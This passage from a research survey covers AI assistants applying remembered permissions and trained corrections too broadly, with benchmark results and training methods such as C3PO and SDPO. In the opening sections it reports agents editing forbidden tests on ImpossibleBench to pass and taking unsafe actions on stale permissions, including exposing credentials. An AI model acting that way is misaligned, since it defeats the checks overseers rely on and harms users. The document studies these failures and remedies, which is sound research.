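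Transcripts caused far less harm here than in the permission experiment. Only Sonnet 4.6 did worse with them than with no memory. A safety filter ended 91% of Fable 5's transcript sessions, so its result means little. The transcripts may have preserved the evidence that the earlier tests were out of date, such as records of deliberate changes to the code. An agent with only the rule would have less reason to look for such evidence again.

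The same notes also increased cheating on ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. The prompt forbids changing the tests. Opus 4.8's cheating rate rose 45 percentage points, from 29% to 74%, compared with increases of 19 points for Opus 4.7, 16 for Sonnet 5 and 4 for Sonnet 4.6. In one run, Sonnet 5 dismissed the ban on changing tests as boilerplate.

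The cheating rate of Fable 5, the most capable model, rose only from 18% to 19%, but this counts runs that hit the 300-message limit as honest. Among the runs it finished, the rate rose from 22% to 34%, so the model was less resistant than it appears from the overall rates.

Routine notes can cause other kinds of harm. *Remembering More, Risking More* gives the example of a coding assistant that writes a note on how to run a health check, then exposes credentials by following the note in a later session.

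### How often models use irrelevant memories

An assistant in daily use may hold dozens of memories, most of them irrelevant to the current request. Three benchmarks from 2026 test whether models can identify the relevant ones. They supply the memories ready-made, so they test only the second failure, overbroad use.

*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) introduced RPEval, which also tests people. In a typical case, a user who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for something to fall asleep to. Given one preference and one request, people recognized 86% of the irrelevant preferences. DeepSeek-V3 recognized 38%, GPT-4.1 28%, GPT-5 12% and Qwen2.5-7B 6%, even though the models' prompt included an instruction to consider relevance.

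Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences, but four models from different developers are too few to establish a trend. The order of the first three models fits their conclusion, but Qwen2.5-7B, by far the smallest, did worst.

Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models on PersistBench. In the median model, memories from an unrelated part of the user's life improperly affected the answer in 53% of cases. The researchers searched for cases that made models fail and counted a failure if any one of three answers was bad, so this figure doesn't estimate how often the problem occurs in ordinary use. The comparison between models is more informative, especially alongside a control set in which the model needed its memories.

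| Model | Misused an unrelated memory | Failed to use a relevant one fully |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 4% |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 91% | 12% |

The second column suggests that GPT-4o often ignored its memories, which would explain why it looks careful in the first. Claude Opus 4.5 did fairly well on both, so the two goals don't have to conflict. Larger models were not consistently better within a family. Reasoning before the answer reduced misuse in one family and increased it in another.

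In *MemCalib*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) judged each statement in a memory separately. For example, when a user asks about fertility tests, the fact that they have been trying to conceive for three years should determine the advice, their age should affect it slightly, and where a coin tray is stored should not affect it. GPT-5.6 did best of the nine models in the main comparison, but it overused at least one statement in 53% of its answers and underused at least one in 36%. Eight of the nine models overused memory more often than they underused it. The exception, Qwen3-8B, had a better overall score than the larger Qwen3.5-35B.

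Users don't necessarily prefer more personal answers either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared answers to their own past questions, written with and without their saved memories. When the model had ordinary instructions, they preferred the answer with memories 39% of the time and the one without 42%, and the rest were ties. When the prompt encouraged the model to use memories wherever possible, they preferred the answer with memories 35% of the time and the one without 49%. Automatic judges chose the answers with memories much more often than the users did, so training on such judges' scores could teach a model to overuse its memory.

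### Attempts to limit overreach

Liang and colleagues proposed several remedies but did not test them. Models could learn to record the task and occasion with each permission. The surrounding software could ask the user before a model takes an irreversible action based on a remembered preference. Training could teach models to treat old preferences as evidence rather than instructions when the stakes are high.

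In their experiments, diluting the permission with other information did not solve the problem. Adding about 1,200 characters on unrelated interests, such as gardening, changed the rate of unsafe actions by at most five percentage points. A longer profile reduced Sonnet 4.6's average rate from 80% to 53%, mainly because fewer of its notes stated a standing rule, but the notes that did state one were about as harmful as before.

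*TellOnce* (2026) describes a system that limits the scope of the corrections it saves. It extracts the requested behaviour and its scope, conditions and exceptions. It doesn't save instructions for a single task as lasting rules or activate rules whose scope is unclear. "No need to check with me" would either end with the clean-up or remain inactive. This addresses notes that are too broad, but an agent could still apply a well-limited rule too widely.

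*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) reports that editing a bad note works better than taking the remark back in conversation. The study concerned users' claims rather than permissions. Two messages asking an agent to edit its notes reduced later failures from about 36% to 30%, although three-quarters of the claims stayed in the notes. One strong instruction when the agent was writing the notes worked about as well as the two later messages.

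General warnings tend to reduce one error but increase the other. In *MemSyco-Bench*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) told a model to use memories only when appropriate. When it had the full earlier conversation, its accuracy rose by 32 points on questions where a memory conflicted with the evidence. But accuracy fell by 13 to 21 points on questions where the model should have used a valid preference. Asking "Are you sure?" lowered average accuracy by 10 to 28 points. Like a clarification request to a child, the question doesn't indicate what was wrong.

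Filtering has the same drawback. Pulipaka and colleagues showed models only the memories that software scored as close enough in meaning to the request. The strictest filter reduced misuse of unrelated memories from 50% to zero, but raised failures to use relevant ones from 20% to 97%. Closeness in meaning is a poor guide to when a memory applies. For example, a preference for rhythmic music is close in meaning to a request for bedtime music, but it shouldn't affect the answer.

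Feng and colleagues had more success with a prompting method based on how people phrase requests. For each way of using a preference, the model predicts what the user would have typed if they had wanted that, then compares it with the actual request. For example, someone who wanted rhythmic music at bedtime would probably have mentioned it. In tests with several preferences at once, the share of answers that handled every preference correctly rose from 1% to 24%.

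Training has produced the largest improvements. Cao and colleagues' method, MemCalib-RL, starts with a judge model that rates how far each statement in memory influenced an answer. The training software then removes particular statements from the prompt and recalculates the probability of every word in the same answer:

d = ln P(word, with the statements) − ln P(word, without them)

A positive d means that the statements made the word more probable. If the answer overused the statements, words with a positive d receive most of the penalty. If it underused them, the penalty falls mainly on words with a negative d, which the model wrote even though the statements made them less probable. This deals with the credit-assignment problem that arises when one score covers a whole answer. The results for Qwen3-8B follow.

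| Training | Answers that overused a statement | Answers that underused one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 62% |
| Imitating good answers to 4,000 examples | 33% | 50% |
| Imitating good answers to 12,000 examples | 21% | 38% |
| 4,000 examples, then one overall score per answer | 36% | 19% |
| 4,000 examples, then MemCalib-RL | 23% | 12% |

Cao and colleagues stress that only MemCalib-RL reduced both errors in all three models they trained, but this comparison is with models that had imitated 4,000 examples. Every method reduced both errors compared with the untrained models, so MemCalib-RL's advantage is how much it reduced the two together.

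Its balance carried over only partly to a different test, RPEval. Without further training, the same Qwen3-8B handled 78% of preferences correctly, up from 62%, but the share it wrongly ignored rose from 3.5% to 8.8%. MemCalib's irrelevant statements are mostly facts like the location of the coin tray, so it is unknown whether this training would stop an agent from treating permission for a clean-up as permission for a payment.

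## Training a model on one verbal correction

When an assistant saves a correction as a note, the model has to decide in every later conversation whether the note applies. Developers can instead train the correction into the model's weights. The model then follows the correction without a reminder, but the prompt no longer contains any words that limit when it applies.

Training requires examples, and a user who says "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss" hasn't provided any. The usual solution is to show the model the correction and let it try again. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) observes that models often fix a wrong first attempt after receiving a critique. Developers can then train the model to give the corrected answer on the first try. *RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024), the first direct study of overreach from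 verbal feedback, took this approach.

### From one sentence to a training set

C3PO is a method for training a model on one verbal correction, such as one that begins, "For specific Python coding questions, respond with only a code snippet". It first prompts GPT-4 for categories of question slightly broader than the correction, such as data structures in various languages. For each category, GPT-4 then writes questions to which the correction applies, such as "Write a basic Queue class in Python."

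The model being trained first answers each question as usual, perhaps with some code and two paragraphs of explanation. It then receives that answer and the correction, and rewrites the answer to leave only the code. This produces an original and a revised answer to each question without a person having to write either.

The revised answer resembles a reformulation, except that the model produces it for itself, so its quality is limited by how well the model understands the correction. The revised answer also omits the phrase "for specific Python coding questions", which set the correction's scope. The model has to infer that scope from the questions in the training set, and if they are all about Python code, no example shows where the correction stops applying.

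*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) ranks training methods by how much of the feedback they preserve, with learning from pairs of better and worse answers preserving the least. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method at the other end of this ranking, which trains a model on answers together with the feedback they received, so the words stay in the input.

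### Imitation and preference training

The simpler way to use the revised answers is context distillation, in which the model learns to imitate them without seeing the correction. Training minimizes

imitation loss = − average of ln P(revised answer, given the question)

The loss is small when the model gives the revised answers a high probability. It does not include the original answers, which become less probable only because probabilities must add up to 1.

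Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses both answers. For each answer, it measures how far training has changed the log-probability:

gain = ln P(answer, after training) − ln P(answer, before training)

DPO loss = − average of ln σ(β × (gain of revised answer − gain of original answer))

The function σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Before training, both gains are 0, so σ is one half. The loss falls as the revised answer's gain rises relative to the original's. As with the surprisal differences that Guo and colleagues used, only the difference matters, so the loss can fall even if both answers become less probable.

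The constant β controls how closely the model stays to its earlier behaviour. Stephan and colleagues show that, with enough training, DPO on their pairs would lead to

P(after training) ∝ P(original) × (P(revised) ÷ P(original))^(1/β)

Suppose the model originally gives only code 20% of the time, and its revisions do so 80% of the time. With β = 1, training would reproduce the 80%. With β = 2, it would reach only 50%. With β = 0.1, the value used in the paper, training would raise the ratio of the revised odds to the original odds to the tenth power, and nearly 100% of answers would be only code. DPO can therefore exaggerate a correction, although a short training run won't reach this limit.

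The formula covers only the kinds of question in the training data and doesn't determine how the model behaves on others. Overreach is most likely on related questions outside the training data, and *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) found that the part of DPO that makes rejected answers less probable shapes the model's behaviour on them.

### Questions that only look relevant

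C3PO adds two further sets of questions to show the model where the correction doesn't apply. These are some of the examples for the Python correction:

| Type of question | Examples | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| In-scope | "Write a basic Queue class in Python"; "How can I implement backprop in Python?" | Give only code |
| Near-scope | "Is Python or Julia more popular for NLP?"; a request to recommend C++ libraries for tree structures | Answer as before |
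| Unrelated | "When did the Haitian revolution begin?"; "Can you explain relativity in a paragraph?" | Answer as before |

Near-scope questions correspond to irregular verbs like "go", because the rule seems to apply to both but does not. For example, a question about Python's popularity mentions Python, but a code snippet would not answer it.

The comparison holds only partly. A child has to learn each exception separately because nothing about "go" predicts "went". A learner who understands why someone might want only code can work out that the question about Julia is exempt without having seen it before. The learner can therefore learn something general about the correction's limits from near-scope examples, whereas a child who hears "went" learns little about the past tense of "bring".

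C3PO trains on all three sets at once:

C3PO loss = DPO loss on in-scope pairs + λ₁ × imitation loss on unrelated questions + λ₂ × imitation loss on near-scope questions

The first term teaches the correction. The other two preserve the model's earlier behaviour by training it to imitate the answers it gave before any training. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much these examples count, as the share of exceptions did in Sabatelli's sine wave experiment. Stephan and colleagues found that both weights had to be above zero. They set λ₁ to 0.2. Raising λ₂ above 0.1 sharply reduced adherence to the correction but barely reduced overreach.

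### How C3PO compared with simpler methods

The study used 100 corrections, each meant to apply only in some situations. The researchers wrote half of them and GPT-4 wrote the other half. The model was Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model from 2023. For each correction, the training and test data together included 960 near-scope and 960 unrelated questions.

A judge compared each new answer with the original model's answer to the same question. The score was 1 if only the new answer followed the correction, 0 if both or neither did, and −1 if only the original answer did. For 14 of the corrections, such as those about length or particular words, the judge was a set of simple rules. For the rest, it was GPT-4, which could give any score between −1 and 1.

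In-scope adherence is the average score on questions to which the correction applies. Out-of-scope change is the average size of the score, ignoring its sign, on near-scope and unrelated questions. The overall score combines them:

overall = (in-scope adherence + 1 − out-of-scope change) ÷ 2

| Method | In-scope adherence | Out-of-scope change | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 | 0.587 |
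| Correction in the prompt, with reasoning first | 0.402 | 0.246 | 0.578 |
| Context distillation | 0.470 | 0.269 | 0.601 |
| Context distillation with negative examples | 0.367 | 0.133 | 0.617 |
| DPO alone | 0.326 | 0.517 | 0.405 |
| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 | 0.707 |

The prompt in the first row included an instruction to apply the correction only where it was relevant, but the model's answers changed almost as much where the correction was irrelevant as where it applied. C3PO reduced the unwanted change by 70%, but it also reduced adherence by about a sixth.

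In the second row, the model first reasoned about whether the correction applied. This step removed 51% of the change on irrelevant questions, where ideally it would have removed all of it, and 41% on relevant questions, where ideally it would have removed none. Mistral 7B was evidently poor at judging relevance, so the extra step mostly made it follow the correction less often on both kinds of question. A more capable model might benefit far more from the same instruction.

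Adding negative examples to context distillation also halved its out-of-scope change, but reduced adherence by 22%. C3PO uses the same near-scope and unrelated examples, so they can't explain its advantage on their own. Adherence probably fell because in-scope and near-scope questions resemble each other. Training the model to keep its old style on "Is Python or Julia more popular for NLP?" also makes that style more probable when someone asks for a Python function. Imitation has no loss term that directly opposes this, whereas DPO makes the old answer less probable on the questions where it is wrong.

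DPO alone scored lower overall than a model that ignored the correction, which would score about 0.5. Adding examples where the correction did not apply raised adherence from 0.326 to 0.563 in cases where it did apply. This suggests that DPO without these examples damaged the model's answers in general. In a preliminary search, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.05, which lets the trained model differ more from the original, also reduced adherence and increased overreach.

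Restraining the model more tightly can also do harm. When Stephan and colleagues trained the model to match its original probabilities for every possible token on out-of-scope questions, instead of just imitating its original answers, its adherence to the corrections fell substantially.

The main experiment compared the model before and after a single pass through the training data, so it couldn't show a U-shaped curve. In the preliminary search, further passes made little difference and sometimes increased overreach. There was no sign that the model would first apply a correction too widely and then learn its limits, as children do with "-ed".

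Stephan and colleagues also tested whether a model could combine corrections it had learned separately. They had trained each correction with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small set of adjustments to them. For ten pairs of corrections, they added the two sets of adjustments. Adherence and out-of-scope change were almost the same as when each correction was used alone. The test doesn't show how many corrections a model could combine this way, or what would happen if two of them conflicted.

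### Problems with the scores

GPT-4 wrote half the corrections and all the in-scope and near-scope questions, and it also judged most of the answers. A mistake about a correction's scope could therefore affect both the questions and the judgments. C3PO treats an explanation as a failure when someone asks "How can I implement backprop in Python?", though that person may well want one.

The judge checked only whether an answer followed the correction. If the correction was about length, a model whose answers became less accurate but stayed the same length would show no out-of-scope change. The in-scope score also depends on the original model. If the original model already followed a correction half the time, even perfect adherence after training would score only about 0.5 under the simple rules.

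Ignoring the sign creates another problem, because chance differences between answers no longer cancel out. Suppose a model includes a metaphor in half its answers. Two of its answers to the same question will differ in whether they contain one half the time, so a correction about metaphors would appear to cause an out-of-scope change of 0.5 even if it had no effect. Comparing the original model with itself would show how much of C3PO's 0.150 is noise. The ranking of the methods is more reliable than the individual values, since all of them were tested on the same questions.

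The test questions also came from the same categories and the same author as the training questions, so C3PO might do worse on near-scope questions from real users.

These figures describe what one small model did in early 2024. Prompting in particular has improved since then, as GPT-5.2's low rate of misused memories indicates. The trade-off between following a correction and limiting where it applies has lasted longer.

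### Training that changes less of each answer

Ordinary context distillation trains a model on complete answers that it might never have written itself. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, instead let the model (the student) answer without the instruction, and compare it at each token with a teacher that can see the instruction:

loss at each token = sum over possible tokens of P(student) × ln(P(student) ÷ P(teacher))

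The student has little to learn where the instruction doesn't change the teacher's choice of words. When a small Qwen2.5 model learned safety instructions this way, its accuracy on unrelated medical questions stayed about the same, and ended about 4 points higher than after ordinary context distillation.

In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) train models on users' real follow-up messages. Like Cao and colleagues' MemCalib-RL, their method compares each token's probability with and without a piece of text, in this case the user's next message. Training then moves each token's probability in the direction the message moved it. A request for a formal version of an email greatly lowered the probability of words like "Hey" and "Quick". When the next message was an unrelated sum, the probabilities barely changed, so the model learned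 almost nothing from it.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 14,000 conversations. Its score for following instructions rose from 83.9 to 85.0, and none of its other benchmark scores fell. The smaller Qwen3-4B improved more on general requests but lost 1.2 points on difficult mathematics and coding tasks. These benchmarks can detect general damage, but not whether a request for formality in a work email also made the model formal in emails to friends.

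The form of the feedback affects how much of an answer changes. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) compared a critique of each reasoning step with a complete reference solution. The critique changed only the tokens where the reasoning failed. The reference solution pushed the model to change every token, even in correct steps, because another derivation is bound to use different words. The average score was 5.27 points higher with the critique. *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026) restricts training itself to the passages that needed correcting.

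Like a parent's reformulation, such precise feedback shows the learner which words were wrong, but the learner still has to find out where else those words would be wrong.

Training a model on a correction can also make it respond worse to later reminders. *When Context Returns* (2026) found that models sometimes performed worse when a prompt repeated an instruction they had already learned in training.

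### Spread to similar situations in newer models

Near-scope tests have become more common in research on how bad behaviour spreads after fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples). No user corrects the model in these studies, but they also measure how far a trained behaviour spreads.

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, trained four Qwen3 and Llama 3 models on answers that were right in their own setting. One set recommended sharing or keeping research data, which is good practice in science. The models then gave similar advice about the private data of app users, and unacceptable answers to privacy questions rose from 0.2–2.4% before training to 11.9–31.2% afterwards. Training on answers about selecting farm animals by sex raised the rate of unacceptable answers to questions about equality between people from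 at most 3.4% to between 29% and 51%.

The same models hardly changed on three general tests of alignment. A developer who checked only unrelated questions would have missed the problem, which is a good reason to report near-scope results separately. Rewording the questions reduced the effect but didn't remove it, so shared vocabulary explains only part of it. Bakman and colleagues found that the models had similar internal representations of the training and test questions, and that training shifted both in the same direction.

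Adding good answers from the affected field reliably helped, while adding general safety examples did not, even when they outnumbered the training examples four to one. This supports C3PO's use of near-scope examples, but that approach requires developers to know in advance where a behaviour will spread.

Mai and Kaczér (2026) offer a way around that requirement in *ContextLift*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on bad security, legal or medical advice mixed with good answers to general requests. Afterwards, only 2 to 6% of the model's answers to broad questions were bad. But the bad answers returned when the question followed a sentence describing a user's situation that resembled the training data. The model had never seen such a sentence followed by a good answer.

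To fix this, Mai and Kaczér copied sentences about users' situations from the bad-advice data and attached them to general requests, leaving the good answers unchanged. The table shows the percentage of bad answers when a revealing sentence came before the question. Every row used the same number of added examples.

| Good examples added to the training data | Security | Legal | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
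| General requests | 18.9 | 41.9 | 58.2 |
| Half as many requests, each used twice | 22.1 | 39.8 | 59.1 |
| The same, with everyday situations added to the copies | 6.0 | 15.3 | 22.3 |
| The same, with situations from the training data added | 2.6 | 6.1 | 12.8 |

The model still gave bad advice on 93 to 99% of questions in the field it was trained on, so the method limited the spread of the trained behaviour without weakening it. Negative examples had failed to do this for context distillation in 2024. The result comes from one fairly small model, and most of the remaining errors occurred in the hardest near-scope cases, where the added sentence implied a request for advice in the trained field.

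Gentler training is a less promising remedy. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models on unsafe or flattering answers in one field and tested them in others. Across many settings, the rates of the trained behaviour inside and outside the field followed roughly the same line:

z(rate outside) = a + b × z(rate inside)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 16%, 50% and 84% become about −1, 0 and 1. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line, so the behaviour spread less only because the model had learned it less well. Stephan and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2024 among older methods, where those that followed corrections best also tended to apply them most where they didn't belong.

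Choosing which layers of the network to train can change the slope, b. When unsafe medical advice spread to questions about home repairs, b was 0.63 if only the first three layers were trained and 0.37 if only the last three were. If unsafe answers rose from 50% to 84% on medical questions and started at 16% on home repair questions, the home repair rate would rise to about 36% with the first three layers trained and 26% with the last three. For flattery, the choice of layers made no difference, and flattery was about as common in new fields as in the training field. Corrections about tone might spread in the same way, but this study did not test them.

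### Training on reasons and limits

A correction's scope is often clearer from its purpose than from its wording. If a user wants only code because they paste it straight into a program, the correction doesn't apply to a question about how popular the Julia programming language is. Including such reasons in training affects what a model learns from identical examples.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with cheese preferences in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They first trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B on documents explaining the same preferences. The first copy's documents attributed them to a liking for affordable things, and the second's to a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on the same conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art and transport, while the second favoured American positions on economic and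 cultural questions.

The reason therefore determined where the preference spread, but did not confine it to cheese. A badly chosen reason could make overreach worse. For example, "Because I'm in a hurry" would justify short answers to almost any question, including those where the user needs a warning.

Another of their experiments is more relevant to overreach. Models that had learned a set of bare rules sometimes reinterpreted them to justify harmful actions. Li and colleagues compared two ways of expanding the rules to about the same length. Explaining the reasons for the rules cut this misuse from 20% to 2% in a Qwen2.5 model, while adding more detailed rules cut it to 12%. In a Qwen3 model, explanations cut it from 6% to 0%, and more detailed rules cut it to 2%. Anthropic similarly reports that demonstrations of good behaviour are often insufficient, and that teaching the principles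 behind that behaviour can work better.

Reasons given in training can also appear in a model's explanations of its choices. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a model trained on rules justified by American interests cited those interests when asked why it had chosen a cheese. A model trained on the rules alone mostly gave other reasons, such as liking Monterey Jack. Tests of behaviour in new situations are stronger evidence, because a model's explanation doesn't prove what caused its choice.

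Written reasoning in the training examples can also help contain a behaviour. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V3.1 with a cue taken word for word from its training data and found that including reasoning in the examples reduced bad answers from 18.4% to 3.1%.

Developers can also state the limit in the training prompt. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) notes that describing a trait in the prompt during training can make the trait less common under other prompts, presumably because the model connects the trait with the description. For the Python correction, developers would train the model on code-only answers when the prompt asks for them and on ordinary answers otherwise.

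*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tested this kind of division for unwanted traits and found that varying the prompts for the ordinary examples further reduced their spread. Mistakenly placing ordinary answers under the special prompt did little harm, but placing answers with the unwanted trait under ordinary prompts substantially increased the trait's spread. If the same holds for corrections, mistakenly pairing a near-scope question with a code-only answer would do more harm than pairing an in-scope question with an explanation.

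## Training a model on one correction after another

An assistant in regular use would receive many corrections, and training on each could disturb what it learned from the others. Suppose a developer trains it to answer Python coding questions with only code, and it then gives only code when someone asks how popular Python is. Later feedback might teach it to limit this to coding questions. Its answers about popularity would then have started out good, become worse and recovered, much as a child says "went", then "goed", then "went" again.

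The main studies of training on verbal feedback don't show whether a series of corrections leads to U-shaped learning, because none of them repeatedly tests a model during such a series on questions the corrections shouldn't affect. Stephan and colleagues tested their method, C3PO, on such questions, but only before and after a single correction. Kleine Buening and colleagues followed a model through three preferences in a row, but those preferences applied to every answer. Tayal and colleagues list four open challenges for the field, but they don't include where a correction should apply or how to handle repeated rounds of correction.

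The nearest established effect comes from research on networks that learn one task after another.

### The stability gap

In *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022) trained image classifiers on sequences of tasks and tested them after every update instead of only at the end of each task. Accuracy on old tasks dropped sharply as soon as training on a new one began, then partly recovered, a pattern they named the stability gap.

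In one experiment, a network learned to recognize 100 kinds of object in 20 tasks of five kinds each, while also training on a small store of earlier images, a method called replay. At the end, its accuracy averaged 32.9% over all the tasks. But the lowest accuracy it had reached on each earlier task averaged 0.5%, so its accuracy on nearly every one had at some point fallen almost to zero. When the network was tested only every 1,000 updates, the average low was 3.6%, and the usual tests at the end of each task don't show the drops.

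The gap was larger when the tasks differed more. In a series of three handwritten-digit tasks, each task rotated the images further. The lowest accuracies on earlier tasks averaged 94.3% with 10-degree steps and 69.2% with 80-degree steps, although the final accuracy was only 6.6 points lower with the larger steps.

To explain the gap, De Lange and colleagues split each update into two parts:

update = α × push to learn the new task + (1 − α) × push to keep the old ones

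When training on the new task starts, the network already does about as well as it can on the old examples, so the gradient from those examples is close to zero. The first updates are therefore driven almost entirely by the new task. They damage the old skill, which increases the gradient from the old examples, and the network then relearns what it lost.

This can happen even when one solution suits both tasks. Take a network with only two weights, a and b. The old task requires a = b, the new one requires a = 1, and training minimizes

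total error = ½(a − b)² + ½(a − 1)²

Both weights start at 0, where the old task is perfect, and each step moves them by half the gradient.

| Step | a | b | Old-task error (a − b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Much later | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the first step, only the new task has any error, and that error changes only a. The resulting mismatch between a and b then moves b in the same direction, until both weights reach 1. The old task's error rose and then fell even though the old task was part of the training from the first step.

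*Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* (2024) cites similar results for real networks. The stability gap appears even when training replays all the old data, and even when every task comes from the same distribution, so a shortage of old examples can't be the only explanation.

Penalizing a model for moving away from its old version doesn't prevent the gap either, because the penalty is zero until the model has moved. The distance penalties common in feedback training also start at zero, though nobody has shown that they lead to a gap when one correction follows another.

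In *Efficient Continual Pre-training by Mitigating the Stability Gap*, Guo, Fu and colleagues (2024) found a similar curve in language models. They trained a model with 3 billion weights on 50 billion tokens of medical text and tested it every 5 billion. Its average score on medical questions fell at first, then recovered and passed its starting level, while its predictions of medical text improved throughout. They suggest that the model was gaining medical knowledge but temporarily losing some of its ability to follow instructions, which it needed to answer the questions. Scores on general tasks also fell and recovered, which fits this explanation. If corrections work the same way, a model could at first get worse even at what the correction is meant to improve.

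A model that recovers from the initial drop may still have lasting damage. In *Collapse, Repair, and Drift* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), three speech recognition models learned five Chinese dialects. At the middle of three learning rates (which set the size of each update), errors in Mandarin rose steeply within a few updates. In two of the models, errors soon fell again, even though the training data contained only the dialects. Both models remained worse at Mandarin than before. When the researchers altered the early updates to avoid the steep rise, recognition of Mandarin still got worse later.

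### How the gap differs from overregularization

A stability gap starts when the training data changes. But children hear both "walked" and "went" before, during and after the months when they say "goed". Sabatelli's network is therefore a closer counterpart to overregularization, because it lost and regained exceptions while its data stayed the same. The 1986 network learned mostly irregular verbs and was then trained on many regular ones, so its case was closer to a stability gap.

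The errors can also differ. Overregularization produces the answer the rule would give, whereas a skill disturbed by new training can fail in any way. A model that answers the question about Python's popularity with a code snippet is overapplying the correction. If it writes an inaccurate paragraph instead, the new training has more likely damaged something else.

Training a model on successive corrections could cause overregularization or U-shaped learning. Each new correction changes the training data, which could cause a stability gap. If developers include near-scope questions from the start, as C3PO does, the model gets examples of the rule and its exceptions together, as a child does.

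### Learning from a stream of feedback

Three recent methods can learn from feedback round after round. In the feedback-conditional policy of Luo and colleagues, the input is a question with a piece of feedback placed before it. Training adjusts the weights to make the answer that received this feedback more probable:

loss = − average of ln P(answer, given the feedback and the question)

Bad answers are useful in training because the model learns which answers go with which feedback. After training, a user puts praise before a question to get a good answer. On one set of mathematics problems, the model solved 68.5% with praise in the prompt and 17.1% with harsh criticism. In later rounds, the model answers questions with praise in the prompt, GPT-5-nano gives feedback on those answers, and the model trains on the new answers and feedback.

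Average accuracy on five mathematics tests rose from 27.0% to 28.8% after the initial training and 38.7% after the later rounds. Luo and colleagues also tested whether the model followed formatting instructions, and that score rose from 36.8% to 38.6% and then 39.0%. One of the mathematics tests, AIME25, seems to show a U, with scores of 6.7%, 3.3% and 7.5%, but it has only 30 problems, so the dip amounts to about one problem.

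Repetition did cause one kind of runaway change, in which the model's answers became shorter over successive rounds and training became less stable. This happened when the prompt included praise for being concise. Luo and colleagues suspect a loop in which short answers earned praise and training on them made later answers even shorter. When they removed feedback about length, answers grew longer instead.

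*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which Kleine Buening and colleagues later applied to users' messages. The teacher is the same model with the feedback in its prompt, and training moves the model's token probabilities towards the teacher's.

For programming problems, the feedback consisted of error messages, failed tests and, where available, one of the model's own correct solutions. Adding the failed attempt to the teacher's prompt made the teacher more likely to repeat the failure. Its new program produced the same output as the failed one in 30% of cases, up from 10%, which fits Gumaan's finding that showing an error makes it more likely to be repeated.

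Hübotter and colleagues also tested the finished models on tasks unrelated to programming. They compared SDPO with imitation of the teacher's successful answers and with reinforcement learning from scores alone.

| Test | Before training | Imitation | Scores alone | SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (the trained task) | 27.9 | 42.7 | 41.2 | 48.8 |
| Formatting instructions | 83.9 | 83.7 | 82.2 | 83.2 |
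| Hard user requests | 14.0 | 11.2 | 12.0 | 12.3 |
| Creative writing | 13.7 | 8.9 | 10.8 | 11.1 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 62.5 | 61.9 | 62.3 | 62.9 |

On average, SDPO learned the most and lost the least, but its creative writing score still fell by about a fifth. Models were tested only at the end of training, so the results can't show whether performance dipped and then recovered along the way.

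The teacher in SDPO changes along with the model, so its target can keep moving. Suppose a request for brevity multiplies the odds of a short answer by 4 each time the model trains on it. A model that starts at 20% short answers goes to 50%, 80% and 94%. If the request also multiplies the odds by 1.5 on questions where the user wants detail, short answers there go from 20% to 27%, 36% and 46%. A satisfied user will stop asking for brevity, but by then the increase on questions that need detail may have built up unnoticed. Hübotter and colleagues had to limit how much the teacher changed. When it followed the model, training eventually broke down and the best accuracy was 36.1%, compared with 50.6% when they kept the teacher close to its original version.

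Kleine Buening and colleagues used simulated users to test how quickly SDPO adapts to one person. For a user who liked concise, casual answers, a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original's in over 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions, or about three updates. When the user's preferences reversed after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted to the new ones.

Their longest experiment comes closest to showing a learning curve over successive corrections. One model learned three preferences in turn (no emojis, no filler praise, and short answers with little formatting), with 500 interactions for each. It kept the earlier preferences while learning the later ones, so the experiment showed no U-shaped curve.

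But these preferences are easy to combine, and learning to write short, plain answers probably helps a model avoid emojis and filler. The scores also compared the current model with a copy saved before it learned each preference, so a model that went from no emojis to a few could still beat a copy that used many. The only tests outside the users' preferences were general benchmarks, run in separate experiments on real conversations. Nobody checked whether the model would still use emojis for someone who wanted them.

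### Why a model's own outputs disturb less

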